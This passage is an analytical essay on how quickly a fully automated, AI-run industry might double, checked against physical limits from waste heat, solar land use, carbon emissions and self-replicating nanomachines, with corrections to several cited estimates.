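When a is 0.8, a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14. If engineers made the capital five times as productive, it would double in two months without the delay and five months with it. Past a certain point, shortening the delay speeds up growth more than raising productivity further.

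A commenter on the third part thinks the machines should be smaller. Many industrial processes run about five times faster when the equipment is five times smaller, and the commenter estimates that a miniature machine shop could double in about five weeks. The shop could build full-sized goods later. This might work for cutting and shaping metal, but the commenter concedes that ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule.

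### The fastest possible replication

Davidson and Hadshar estimate an upper limit on speed from how quickly organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complicated machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in warm conditions they mature in a week and lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population can double within days. Rat populations take about six weeks to double. From this, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot populations might eventually double in "days or weeks".

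How fast animals multiply is weak evidence for either an upper or a lower limit on how fast industry could grow. One commenter argues that industry could grow faster than animals multiply, since evolution doesn't select for the fastest possible design. But it could also grow more slowly, because a fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, while a self-sufficient industry would have to mine ore, smelt metal and generate electricity itself.

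In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out a firmer limit from physics. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so the number of such panels couldn't double in less than about a week, even if they needed no other inputs. Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, similarly concludes that only a manufactured energy source, such as solar panels, can sustain growth in the long run. For that, the panels must either return enough energy for what goes into them or be made by robots that are themselves made using robots and energy.

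Binder estimates that, with today's methods, an all-solar electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it, so it could not double faster than about every 13 months. Engineers could shorten this time far more by using less material than by using less energy per kilogram, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Binder sketches a panel of plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year instead of twenty-five. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power line included, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

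The factories that make the panels and cables also take energy to build. At high growth rates each factory is young, so it has had little time to repay that energy. Binder's limit, in simplified form, is

1/g = T + gS,

where T is the payback time without the factories and S measures the energy that the factories add. For this design, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared, which gives growth of about 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays raise that to 16 days. Across the four designs he considers, the figure with delays runs from about 9 to 23 days, provided that materials lose no time in transport.

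These limits apply only to the power supply, and the rest of the economy might double more slowly. Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips could slow growth more than energy does, because they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from first principles. Parts of the design are also unproven. Its solar cells are not in large-scale production, and its batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. An AI model helped develop the design, and the exact figures deserve less trust than the general finding that energy alone doesn't rule out doublings within weeks.

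Some microalgae double every couple of hours, but they can't produce electricity or send energy over long distances. Binder thinks nanotechnology would face the same constraints as his solar grid if it had to store power overnight and move it across a country. If it could use power where and when it was generated, he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

### How much the estimates depend on their assumptions

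Binder's tables are in dollars, which he treats as a close guide to tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. This is reasonable for steel but riskier for "machinery", since a dollar of machinery could go toward a lawnmower or a machine that prints chips, and an economy that builds its own robots would need more of the difficult kind. Prices also include profits, so they may overstate the physical resources needed to make an expensive chip. These two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and nobody knows which is larger. Binder finds similar growth rates using tables from other rich countries, so a peculiarity of the US data is a less likely explanation, but those tables use prices too, so the problem remains.

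Such an error is most likely to matter for chips. One commenter argues that doubling the production of advanced chips every year would be difficult with current technology. Binder, posting as djbinder, replies that chips are a small share of the capital and that the industry could compensate for slow construction by expanding more. He adds that he hasn't studied this bottleneck in detail and might have missed it inside a larger category. His reply addresses the cost of chip factories, but not whether there would be enough specialised equipment and knowledge to build so many at once.

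Full automation is the assumption that matters most. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the historical rate, 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. This result supports Binder's view that automating more tasks can drive growth, but it also suggests that a few tasks left to people could hold back overall growth.

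Binder replies that the remaining tasks would have a large supply of workers. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who had lost other work could switch to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then. His arithmetic is right if people can and will switch jobs, but 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. Humanity's energy use would have to grow about 6,000-fold to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If the workforce neither grew nor worked faster, people could do no more than one task in 6,000 at that scale. A partly automated economy could still become enormous by present standards, but growth on a planetary scale requires almost complete automation.

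Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which he accepts may be right. An Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, comments that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems true of Davidson and Hadshar's note as well. Binder's work does weaken the common argument that physical production can't grow fast enough for such an explosion. Costlier minerals and a switch from fossil fuels to solar or nuclear power would lengthen his estimated doubling times, but only to nearer two years than one.

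### How fast things have grown so far

Nothing in industry has yet grown in the way these estimates describe. The table sets them beside observed growth.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, 1964 to 2024 | 32 years | Observed |
| Number of robots in the world | 6 years | Observed |
| Electricity use of data centres, at 15% a year | 5 years | Observed |
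| Electricity in a newly automated economy, first time | About 4 years | Binder's model |
| Automated economy, 2017 methods, all output reinvested | 9 to 14 months | Binder's model |
| Automated economy, faster existing methods | 4 to 8 months | Binder's model |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 weeks | Observed |
| Minimal solar grid | 9 to 23 days | Physical limit |

Forethought's six-year doubling time for robots is the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it is about six times as long as the first doublings that Davidson and Hadshar expect. But people built those robots and bought them only where they were cheaper than workers, so the figure reflects demand as much as the speed of production. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Like data centres, however, those products were made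 using resources from a much larger economy, which an industry that had become most of the economy could not do.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs that automation is starting to drive rapid growth, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows them over time. They include faster productivity growth, a larger share of income going to the owners of capital, and more capital for each unit of output. The lab cautions that these signs would be consistent with a takeoff but wouldn't prove that one was coming. A more physical sign could be the pattern in Binder's model, where machinery and metal production double within months while electricity supply is still years from its first doubling.

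## How much energy use would overheat the planet?

Energy use of about 10,000 TW, some 500 times what humanity uses now, would warm the Earth by at least 6 °C through the heat it releases. That is nine doublings of present human energy use, or between 17 and 18 doublings of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. One or two more doublings would probably set off a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated. These figures are for energy from fuel, including nuclear fuel. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway.

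The argument is older than modern AI. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat it produced would be comparable with the Sun's in less than two hundred years. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), calculated that growth of 2.3% a year, which is tenfold every century, would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He meant this to show how absurd it is to extend past growth rates far into the future, not as a prediction. He expects growth to end long before waste heat becomes a concern, because population will level off and fossil fuels will run short. Self-sufficient AI could build its own workers, so a level human population wouldn't limit its growth, but a shortage of fossil fuels would unless it had another source of energy.

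*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) claims to have statistically refuted even steady growth of 1% a year in energy use. If that is right, it undermines forecasts of when the planet would overheat, but it doesn't change the threshold, which depends only on how much energy is in use.

### From energy use to temperature

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. A moving car, for example, stirs the air, which warms slightly as the swirls die away. Murphy's blog, Do the Math, lists a few exceptions, such as light beamed into space and the energy stored in a tall building by lifting its materials. A fast-growing industry would also store some energy in refined metal. But storing even 1% of 10,000 TW this way would require refining about 100 billion tonnes of aluminium a year, over a thousand times today's output.

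The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it to space, and a warmer surface radiates more. Balbi and Lingam use this to work out how much the planet must warm to get rid of any given amount of extra heat:

1. Sunlight reaches the Earth at 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²), measured on a disc facing the Sun. The surface of a sphere is four times as large as that disc, so the average over the whole Earth is 340 W/m². The planet reflects 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 238 W/m², called F here.
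2. A surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is in kelvin. (A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero.) At the Earth's average of 288 K, or 15 °C, this comes to 390 W/m².
3. Greenhouse gases and clouds hold some of that back, and only a fraction τ, about 61%, reaches space. The planet is in balance when F = τσT₀⁴, where T₀ is 288 K.
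4. If industry releases extra heat Q per square metre, the surface warms until F + Q = τσT⁴.

Dividing the last equation by the one before it removes both τ and σ, which leaves a warming of

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1].

Humanity uses 20 TW, which gives a Q of 0.04 W/m² when spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. That is about half the heat supplied by radioactivity inside the Earth, and it warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. Balbi and Lingam compare it with the extra heating from the greenhouse gases that people have added, which is about 70 times as much, at 2.7 W/m². IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators, more recently put the total human influence at 3.10 W/m² in 2025. Energy use would have to grow almost 80-fold for its direct heat to match that. An AI industry that ran on coal or gas would therefore damage the climate through its emissions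 long before its heat mattered.

Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against a climate simulation for the year 2100, in which the continental United States and western Europe release 1.2 W/m². The formula gives 0.36 °C of warming in those regions, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula's estimate is fairly close but too low, and the gap would matter more at higher temperatures.

### How hot is too hot?

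Balbi and Lingam's lower threshold is 6 °C of warming, which they take from a 2018 study by Strona and Bradshaw. In that study's models, which included how species depend on one another, rapid warming of about that size was enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. Heat stress alone would suggest a higher threshold of about 12 °C, at which large parts of the Earth would be too hot for placental mammals, including people, to shed their body heat.

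Warming of 6 °C would not kill everyone by itself, since people could still live in the cooler regions if they could grow enough food there. But using 12 °C as the threshold instead would hardly affect the argument, because energy use would have to double only once more to reach it.

The upper threshold is 42 °C of warming, which would raise the average surface temperature to about 57 °C. Around that temperature, several climate models show a moist greenhouse, in which water vapour rises into the stratosphere, sunlight splits it, and the hydrogen escapes to space until the oceans are gone.

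To find the energy use that would produce a given warming, the formula can be turned round:

Q = F × [(1 + ΔT/T₀)⁴ − 1].

For 6 °C of warming, the temperature ratio is 294/288. Its fourth power is 1.086, so Q is 0.086 × 238, or about 20 W/m². Multiplying by the Earth's surface area gives about 10,000 TW. The table lists the results of the same calculation for the other temperatures, including the boiling point of water.

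| Warming | Extra heat (W/m²) | Energy use (TW) | Doublings from all human energy use | Doublings from data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 20 | 10,000 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| 12 °C | 42 | 22,000 | 10.1 | 18.6 |
| 42 °C | 170 | 88,000 | 12.1 | 20.6 |
| 85 °C (boiling) | 430 | 220,000 | 13.4 | 21.9 |

Once energy use is high enough to damage the biosphere, fewer than five more doublings would boil the oceans. If energy use doubled every year, which is roughly what Binder's automated economy could do, that would take less than five years.

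| Threshold | Starting from | At 2% a year | At 15% a year | Doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | All human energy use | 310 years | 42 years | 9 years |
| 6 °C | Data centres | 610 years | 81 years | 17.5 years |
| 42 °C | All human energy use | 420 years | 56 years | 12 years |
| 42 °C | Data centres | 710 years | 95 years | 21 years |

Balbi and Lingam's own estimate of about 1,000 years at 1% growth starts from about 1800, when the world used about 6,000 TWh a year. At that rate, energy use would reach the 6 °C threshold about 970 years after 1800. But it has grown at about 2% a year since 1800, so about 630 years would remain if it grew at 1% from now on.

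Another of their results seems to be wrong. They calculate that a civilisation could reach only 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic scale of energy use, before its planet became uninhabitable. That is only about 300 to 1,000 TW. By their own formula, 1,000 TW would warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C, less than people have already caused with greenhouse gases. The most likely explanation is that they measured sunlight in multiples of what the Earth receives and then treated the result as watts. The temperature formula doesn't depend on this calculation.

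### Why the oceans would go sooner

Balbi and Lingam accept that their formula underestimates the warming. It uses the same value for the share of heat that escapes through the atmosphere however warm the planet gets, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Melting ice also exposes darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight.

The warming so far gives a rough idea of how much the formula underestimates warming. According to IGCC, human influence had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025. If Murphy's round figure for the present imbalance is right, about 1 W/m² of the 3.10 W/m² behind that warming is still heating the oceans, so the warming has offset only about 2.1 W/m². That is about 0.65 °C for each watt per square metre, compared with 0.30 °C in the formula. At the higher rate, 6 °C of warming would take about 9 W/m², or 4,700 TW. Extrapolating in a straight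 line from 1.4 to 6 °C is only a rough guide, but the correction brings the threshold forward by only a little over one doubling of energy use.

The formula fails at higher temperatures. As the air fills with water vapour, it becomes opaque to heat radiation from below, and only the upper atmosphere can radiate to space. According to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), a thick atmosphere of water vapour therefore emits the same amount of heat however hot the surface becomes. If the planet takes in more than this limit, modest warming cannot restore the balance. The surface keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated and it is hot enough to glow.

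Most estimates of this limit lie between 280 and 310 W/m² (Kane and Miles 2026, *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*). Kane and Miles study planets that the gravity of a nearby star squeezes and heats from the inside. This heat must escape to space just as absorbed sunlight must, so the two can be added together, and the same should be true of heat from power plants. *Tidal Venuses* (2012) had calculated that internal heat could push some planets into a runaway greenhouse. Even Jupiter's moon Io, whose surface is covered in active volcanoes, releases only about 2 W/m², a tenth of what the formula requires for 6 °C of warming on Earth.

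The Earth absorbs 238 W/m² from the Sun. If the limit is 282 W/m², at the low end of the range, that leaves room for 44 W/m² of extra heat, or about 22,000 TW. A limit of 295 W/m², the figure Kane and Miles adopt, leaves room for 57 W/m², or about 29,000 TW.

A more detailed model suggests that runaway warming would begin at a lower level of energy use than this subtraction implies. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional climate model and raised the sunlight in steps. Above about 375 W/m², compared with 341 now, the simulated climate no longer settled at a stable temperature. At the present reflectivity, the planet would absorb about 24 W/m² of the increase, so heat from some 12,000 TW of energy use might have a similar effect. The threshold is lower because a warming planet also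 absorbs more of the sunlight it already receives.

Simpler models had put the threshold even lower. In the three-dimensional model, dry air sinking over the subtropics lets extra heat out, which delays the runaway. Leconte and colleagues also doubt that the oceans would escape to space through a moist greenhouse before the runaway, because the stratosphere in their model stayed too cold and dry. Even so, temperatures on land in the model could reach around 100 °C, while the sea surface stayed much cooler.

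The limit for the oceans is therefore probably between 10,000 and 30,000 TW, well below the 88,000 TW from the simple formula. Growing energy use would reach it about one and a half to three doublings sooner. With 100 W/m² of excess heat, evaporating all the water would still take around 2,000 years, but people would be gone long before then.

### Where the energy comes from

Using coal, oil, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the planet because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar panels add heat only from sunlight that the ground would otherwise have reflected. Wind turbines add almost nothing, since the energy in the wind would have turned to heat anyway. Sunlight collected in space and beamed to Earth also adds heat.

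Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is nearly true of wind, but solar panels are dark and can absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Suppose a black panel turns 20% of sunlight into electricity and covers ground that reflected 30%. For each watt of electricity, the panel absorbs 5 watts of sunlight, 1.5 of which would have gone back to space. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity releases 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity it delivers.

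| Source | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission or fusion plant, one-third efficient | 3 W |
| Black panels, 20% efficient, on ground that reflected 30% | 1.5 W |
| Black panels, 20% efficient, on ocean that reflected 6% | 0.3 W |
| Black panels, 100% efficient, on ground that reflected 30% | 0.3 W |
| Wind | About 0 W |

The table slightly overstates the heating from solar power because it ignores clouds, which would have stopped some of the reflected light from leaving the Earth. It also shows that the count of doublings from data centres is slightly too high. If nuclear plants supplied the data centres' electricity, the total heat would be three times as large and would reach each threshold about 1.6 doublings sooner.

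The heating from solar panels also has a limit. A perfectly black globe would absorb all 340 W/m² of sunlight instead of 238, and the simple formula gives a warming of 27 °C. Kane and Miles's figures suggest that the outcome would be far worse, because 340 W/m² is well above the runaway limit. But panels on the ground couldn't make the planet that dark, because the clouds and air above them account for roughly three-quarters of the sunlight that the Earth reflects. Covering every surface on the planet would add about 25 W/m². The formula gives a warming of about 7 °C for that, although 25 W/m² is close to the amount that set off a runaway greenhouse in Leconte's model. The panels would cover the world's farmland before they reached that extent.

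To go much further, machines would need fusion or a similar power source, which nobody has yet made commercial. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the Earth's coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 644,000 exajoules, which would last two years at 10,000 TW. The deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, holds about 25 million times as much. Breeder reactors, which get far more energy out of each tonne of uranium, could stretch the supply. Today's reactors and fossil fuels couldn't keep the planet at these temperatures through their heat alone, though burning all that coal would do a great deal of harm through carbon dioxide.

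Blocking some sunlight could also prevent overheating. Balbi and Lingam mention doing this with reflective particles in the air or sunshades in space. Offsetting 20 W/m² would mean blocking about 9% of the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs, which is conceivable, but offsetting 170 W/m² would mean blocking over 70% of it, leaving too little light for plants to survive. Blocking sunlight would also reduce the power that the industry could get from solar panels on Earth.

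### Would more efficient chips help?

A more efficient chip does more computation with each joule of energy, but all of that energy still turns into heat. Efficiency reduces total heat only if computation grows more slowly than efficiency improves, and so far computation has grown faster.

There is also a minimum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

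E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Real logic gates release about 100,000 times as much, according to Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, and they note that the limit applies only to an idealised computer working very slowly.

If chips reached Landauer's limit, AI systems could do 100,000 times as much computation as now while producing the same heat. If their computation doubled every year, they would use up that improvement in a little under 17 years, and after that each doubling would also double the heat. Efficiency could therefore delay the problem considerably, and for longer if computation grew slowly, but it couldn't remove it.

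Cooling computers doesn't avoid the limit. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, so a chip at 0.015 K, the temperature at which some quantum computers run, could in theory use one twenty-thousandth as much as a chip at room temperature. But pumping that heat up to room temperature takes at least 20,000 times as much energy as the heat itself, which cancels the gain. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might in principle get below Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a useful computer that does.

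If AI systems also ran the rest of industry, chips would produce little of the heat. Most of it would come from heavy industry, where, based on Binder's figures for iron and aluminium, the energy used could be halved about once more at best.

### Does AI put boiling 67 years away?

Nachtrieb and Smith revived Murphy's argument for AI in April 2026. They call the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C the Kelvin limit, and put it 67 years away if energy use grows by 15% a year. As in their sunlight estimate, the time is k divided by the growth rate, but here

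k = ln[(F/q) × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)].

Here q is present human energy use per square metre, so F/q is about 6,050. Their value of k is 10.0, which divided by 0.15 gives about 67.

That value of k implies a starting temperature of about 255 K, at which a planet with no atmosphere would radiate 238 W/m². The Earth's surface is at 288 K, and starting from that temperature reduces k to 9.3 and the time to 62 years. Murphy accounts for the greenhouse effect differently, by adding a fixed 33 °C to the airless temperature. The three methods give about 850, 430 and 520 W/m², respectively, for the heat needed for boiling, all within one doubling of each other.

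The growth rate is a much bigger problem, because Nachtrieb and Smith again apply the data centres' 15% a year to all human energy use. If only the data centres grew at that rate, boiling would be about 106 years away with Nachtrieb and Smith's starting temperature, or 101 with the correct one. Including the rest of the world's energy use, growing at 2% a year, makes almost no difference, because the data centres would have overtaken it decades earlier.

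A separate simulation in the same paper gives AI a growth rate of 15% and everything else 2%. It doesn't model temperature, so energy use keeps growing until the deuterium runs out around 2200, long after the heat would have boiled the oceans.

*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) calls the 67 years an upper bound because the Earth would be uninhabitable for people long before it reached 100 °C. It is right about the temperature, and under Nachtrieb and Smith's growth assumption, warming would pass 6 °C after 42 years. But 67 years is not an upper bound if growth is slower, and a century of growth at 15% would multiply the size of data centres by about 3.3 million. Nachtrieb and Smith list reasons growth might slow before then, including rising electricity prices and a shortage of new text to train on.

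### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu make a far more alarming claim in the second part of their work, that heat will push the planet past a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. They start from the difference between the heat that the Earth takes in and the heat that it radiates, which they put at 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Warming the planet by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10²³ joules, most of which goes into the oceans. They assume that 0.3 °C remains before the world reaches 1.5 °C above its preindustrial temperature, so

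(0.3 × 4.76 × 10²³) / (2.19 × 10²²) ≈ 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but it has almost nothing to do with AI. The imbalance exists mainly because greenhouse gases keep the Earth from radiating as much as it absorbs. All the data centres in the world released about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules in 2025, which is less than 0.01% of it. Switching every one of them off would remove enough direct heat to lengthen the countdown by less than five hours. (It would also cut carbon emissions, which is a better reason to care about their electricity use.)

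Zhu and Zhu concede that carbon emissions are the main driver of warming and that heat from AI is currently minor. But their equation for Earth's energy imbalance leaves out greenhouse gases and treats the whole imbalance as waste heat from human activity, plus heat from AI, minus the heat AI saves by making the economy more efficient. All human energy use releases heat equal to only about 3% of the imbalance, so even a perfectly efficient economy couldn't eliminate the imbalance by releasing less heat.

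They also describe a future in which unchecked AI growth shortens the countdown to four or five years. For direct heat to do that, AI systems would have to use an average of about 200 to 430 TW over the whole period, starting almost immediately. That is 10 to 20 times humanity's current energy use.

Warming may reach 1.5 °C sooner than Zhu and Zhu say. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) projects that human-caused warming will pass that level in about four years. But passing it wouldn't bring the sudden and irreversible collapse they describe. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because the risks grow with every fraction of a degree. Some ecosystems may collapse near that point, while others may survive much longer.

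### How far the temperature would lag

Zhu and Zhu's figure for the Earth's heat capacity is more useful for estimating how quickly anyone would notice the heat from a runaway industry, a question they don't address. The energy-balance formula gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle, but the actual temperature would lag behind because the oceans take time to warm.

If heat output grows exponentially at rate g, the output at the moment when the planet has actually warmed by 6 °C is roughly

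Q = 20 + 6 × C × g,

where C is the heat capacity per square metre. The first term is the heat that the warmer planet radiates away, and the second is the heat still going into the oceans. The last column of the table shows how much warming that output would eventually cause, by the simple formula.

| Growth in energy use | Delay in reaching 6 °C | Energy use by then (TW) | Eventual warming already in store |
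|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 8 years | 12,000 | 7 °C |
| 15% a year | 6 years | 24,000 | 13 °C |
| Doubling yearly | 3 years | 73,000 | 36 °C |

The delays are probably overestimated for the faster growth rates, because Zhu and Zhu's heat capacity reflects decades in which heat has had time to sink into deep water. A sudden burst of heat would stay nearer the surface and warm the air sooner, especially over land. But with fast growth, warming would still lag well behind energy use. If the industry doubled every year, people who waited for 6 °C of warming before acting would have to shut down about six-sevenths of it to stop further warming.

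## Would land, air and living things fail before the heat limit?

If the industry ran on sunlight or fossil fuel, it would probably use up the land or damage the climate before it reached the heat limit. Today's solar panels would cover all the world's land at about 1,800 TW, less than a fifth of the 10,000 TW at which released heat would warm the planet by 6 °C. If the industry burned coal, oil and gas, the carbon dioxide would warm the planet sooner than the released heat would. An industry that ran on nuclear fission or fusion is the most likely to reach the heat limit first.

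These failures could differ in severity. The loss of one farming region could kill or displace millions of people while most countries kept functioning. Civilisation would collapse if food, power and government failed across most of the world, but hundreds of millions of people might survive. Only human extinction would make the Earth uninhabitable in the full sense.

### Panels on all the land

Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, used satellite images to trace the outlines of 736 American solar plants, 92% of the large plants that opened between 2007 and 2019. The median plant of 2019 produced 1.10 gigawatt-hours a year per hectare with fixed panels and 0.97 with panels that follow the Sun, or an average of 11 to 13 watts per square metre. These figures cover only the ground under and between the panels. At one site in Nevada, that ground made up 945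 of the 1,375 acres the owner leased, so the average over the whole site would be about a third lower.

Better panels, packed more tightly, would yield more. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) assumes sunlight of up to 400 W/m² for eight hours a day and an efficiency of 30%, which gives a generous upper limit of 40 W/m² averaged over 24 hours. The table uses 12 W/m² except in its last row.

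| Land under panels | Area (million km²) | Power (TW) | Doublings from all human energy use | Doublings from data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sahara | 9 | 110 | 2.5 | 11 |
| All desert, sand and bare rock | 28 | 340 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| The same, plus all farms and pasture | 76 | 910 | 5.5 | 14 |
| All land | 149 | 1,800 | 6.5 | 15 |
| All land, at 40 W/m² | 149 | 6,000 | 8.2 | 16.7 |

The industry would fill the barren land after about four doublings of present human energy use. Less than one and a half doublings later, it would also need an area equal to all the world's farms and pasture. If it doubled every year, that last step would take less than 18 months.

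An industry that bought its land would have no reason to leave farmland until last. At three cents a kilowatt-hour, a hectare of panels earns about $33,000 a year, while a hectare of wheat might bring in $1,000 to $2,000. Panels cost far more than seed, so the gap in profit is smaller, but a solar company could still outbid most farmers. Some farmers could keep growing crops between the rows, because panels cover only a quarter to a half of the ground in these solar plants. Bolinger and Bolinger call such shared use a promising way to save farmland. It would help only while the owners wanted crops, and an industry short of power would have reason to fill the gaps with more panels.

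Many people would go hungry early on, and civilisation would be in danger once solar panels covered a large part of the world's 16 million km² of cropland. Extinction would require much greater losses. If 1% of that cropland survived, it could feed about 80 million people at today's yields, provided they could keep control of it.

Deserts aren't empty either. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) places hypothetical solar panels in the Sahara to work out whether astronomers could detect panels on another planet. But it cautions that no significant area of the Earth is uninhabited and that desert solar farms can destroy very fragile ecosystems.

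Very large desert farms would also change the weather elsewhere. Lu and Smith, in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, describe a 2018 modelling study in which panels on 20% of the Sahara set off a feedback. The dark panels heat the air, which rises and draws in moisture from the sea. More rain falls, plants spread, and the plants absorb more sunlight than the sand did. Lu and Smith's own simulations added the rest of the world:

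| Share of the Sahara under panels | Local warming | Global warming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 °C | 0.16 °C |
| 50% | 2.5 °C | 0.39 °C |

*Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover* (2021) reports that the tropical rain belt moved north in these runs, and the Amazon lost roughly as much rain as the Sahara gained. The Amazon forest degraded and the Arctic lost sea ice. The model leaves out Saharan dust, which fertilises the Amazon, so the real damage there could be greater. Solar farms at today's density would supply about 22 TW if they covered 20% of the Sahara, roughly what humanity uses now. A solar industry could therefore disturb rainfall on another continent before its output doubled from that level. This would harm many people but come nowhere near making the planet uninhabitable.

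A nuclear-powered industry would avoid most of this, but it would still need ore. Mines occupy about 100,000 km² today. If mining grew in step with energy use to 10,000 TW, it would cover 50 million km², about as much land as all farms and pasture. This is a crude extrapolation, since many of today's mines produce coal and deeper mines need less surface area. Still, it suggests that heat might not be the first problem, even with fusion power.

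### Burning fossil fuel

Warming from carbon dioxide depends mainly on the total amount that people have emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, estimated that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes 0.45 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Suppose that all human energy use, 633 exajoules a year, came from fossil fuel and doubled every year for six years.

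1. Under smooth growth, the six years would consume (633 / ln 2) × (2⁶ − 1), or about 57,500 exajoules.
2. Today's mix of coal, oil and gas releases about 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per exajoule, which makes 4.3 trillion tonnes.
3. At 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that adds 1.9 °C to the warming so far. The IPCC's range gives 1.2 to 2.7 °C.

So six doublings do add roughly 2 °C. This assumes that nobody captures the carbon and that the whole economy doubles each time. If only data centres grew, starting from their 2025 size, they would need between 14 and 15 doublings to burn as much fuel.

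Slower growth gives carbon a longer lead over heat, because more fuel burns on the way to each level of energy use.

| Growth in energy use | Time until carbon adds 2 °C | Energy use by then (TW) | Eventual warming from direct heat at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 53 years | 57 | 0.03 °C |
| 15% a year | 18 years | 300 | 0.2 °C |
| Doubling yearly | 6 years | 1,300 | 0.8 °C |

With yearly doubling, the lead is narrower than the 2 °C suggests. The IPCC's figure is for emissions spread over decades, but here half of the carbon dioxide would enter the air in the final year, and the resulting warming would take perhaps another decade to develop. It is fairer to compare how much each source would be heating the planet at that moment. If all the new carbon dioxide were still in the air, it would add about 4.5 W/m², compared with 2.5 W/m² of direct heat. If the industry then shut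 down, the direct heat would end that day, but much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

If the IPCC's ratio held that far, carbon alone would add 6 °C after about seven and a half yearly doublings, compared with nine for direct heat. The coal, oil and gas that Nachtrieb and Smith list, nine-tenths of it coal, would in principle last longer than that, about nine and a half years of yearly doubling. Their growth model leaves out carbon emissions and climate change, so it misses the limit that a fossil-fuelled industry would reach first.

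Another 2 °C of warming would greatly harm many people through heat, failed harvests and rising seas, but it is much less certain whether it could bring down civilisation. At 6 °C of warming, the level that Balbi and Lingam link to a collapse of biodiversity, feeding billions of people would be very hard. They also note that a couple of the great extinctions in the fossil record came with temperature changes of around 10 °C. But the cooler regions would probably still be livable, so it is doubtful that carbon alone would cause human extinction.

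### Machines that eat living things

Freitas calculated how quickly microscopic robots could turn all living matter into copies of themselves. He calls this global ecophagy, but it is better known as the grey goo problem, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler raised in the 1980s. Living things would suit such machines because they supply both carbon and energy, whereas ordinary rock holds very little usable energy.

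Freitas estimates that the smallest workable robot would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. He puts all living matter at 5 trillion tonnes, 23% of which is carbon that could end up in robots. If their total mass grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 100 seconds, starting from a single robot, the conversion takes

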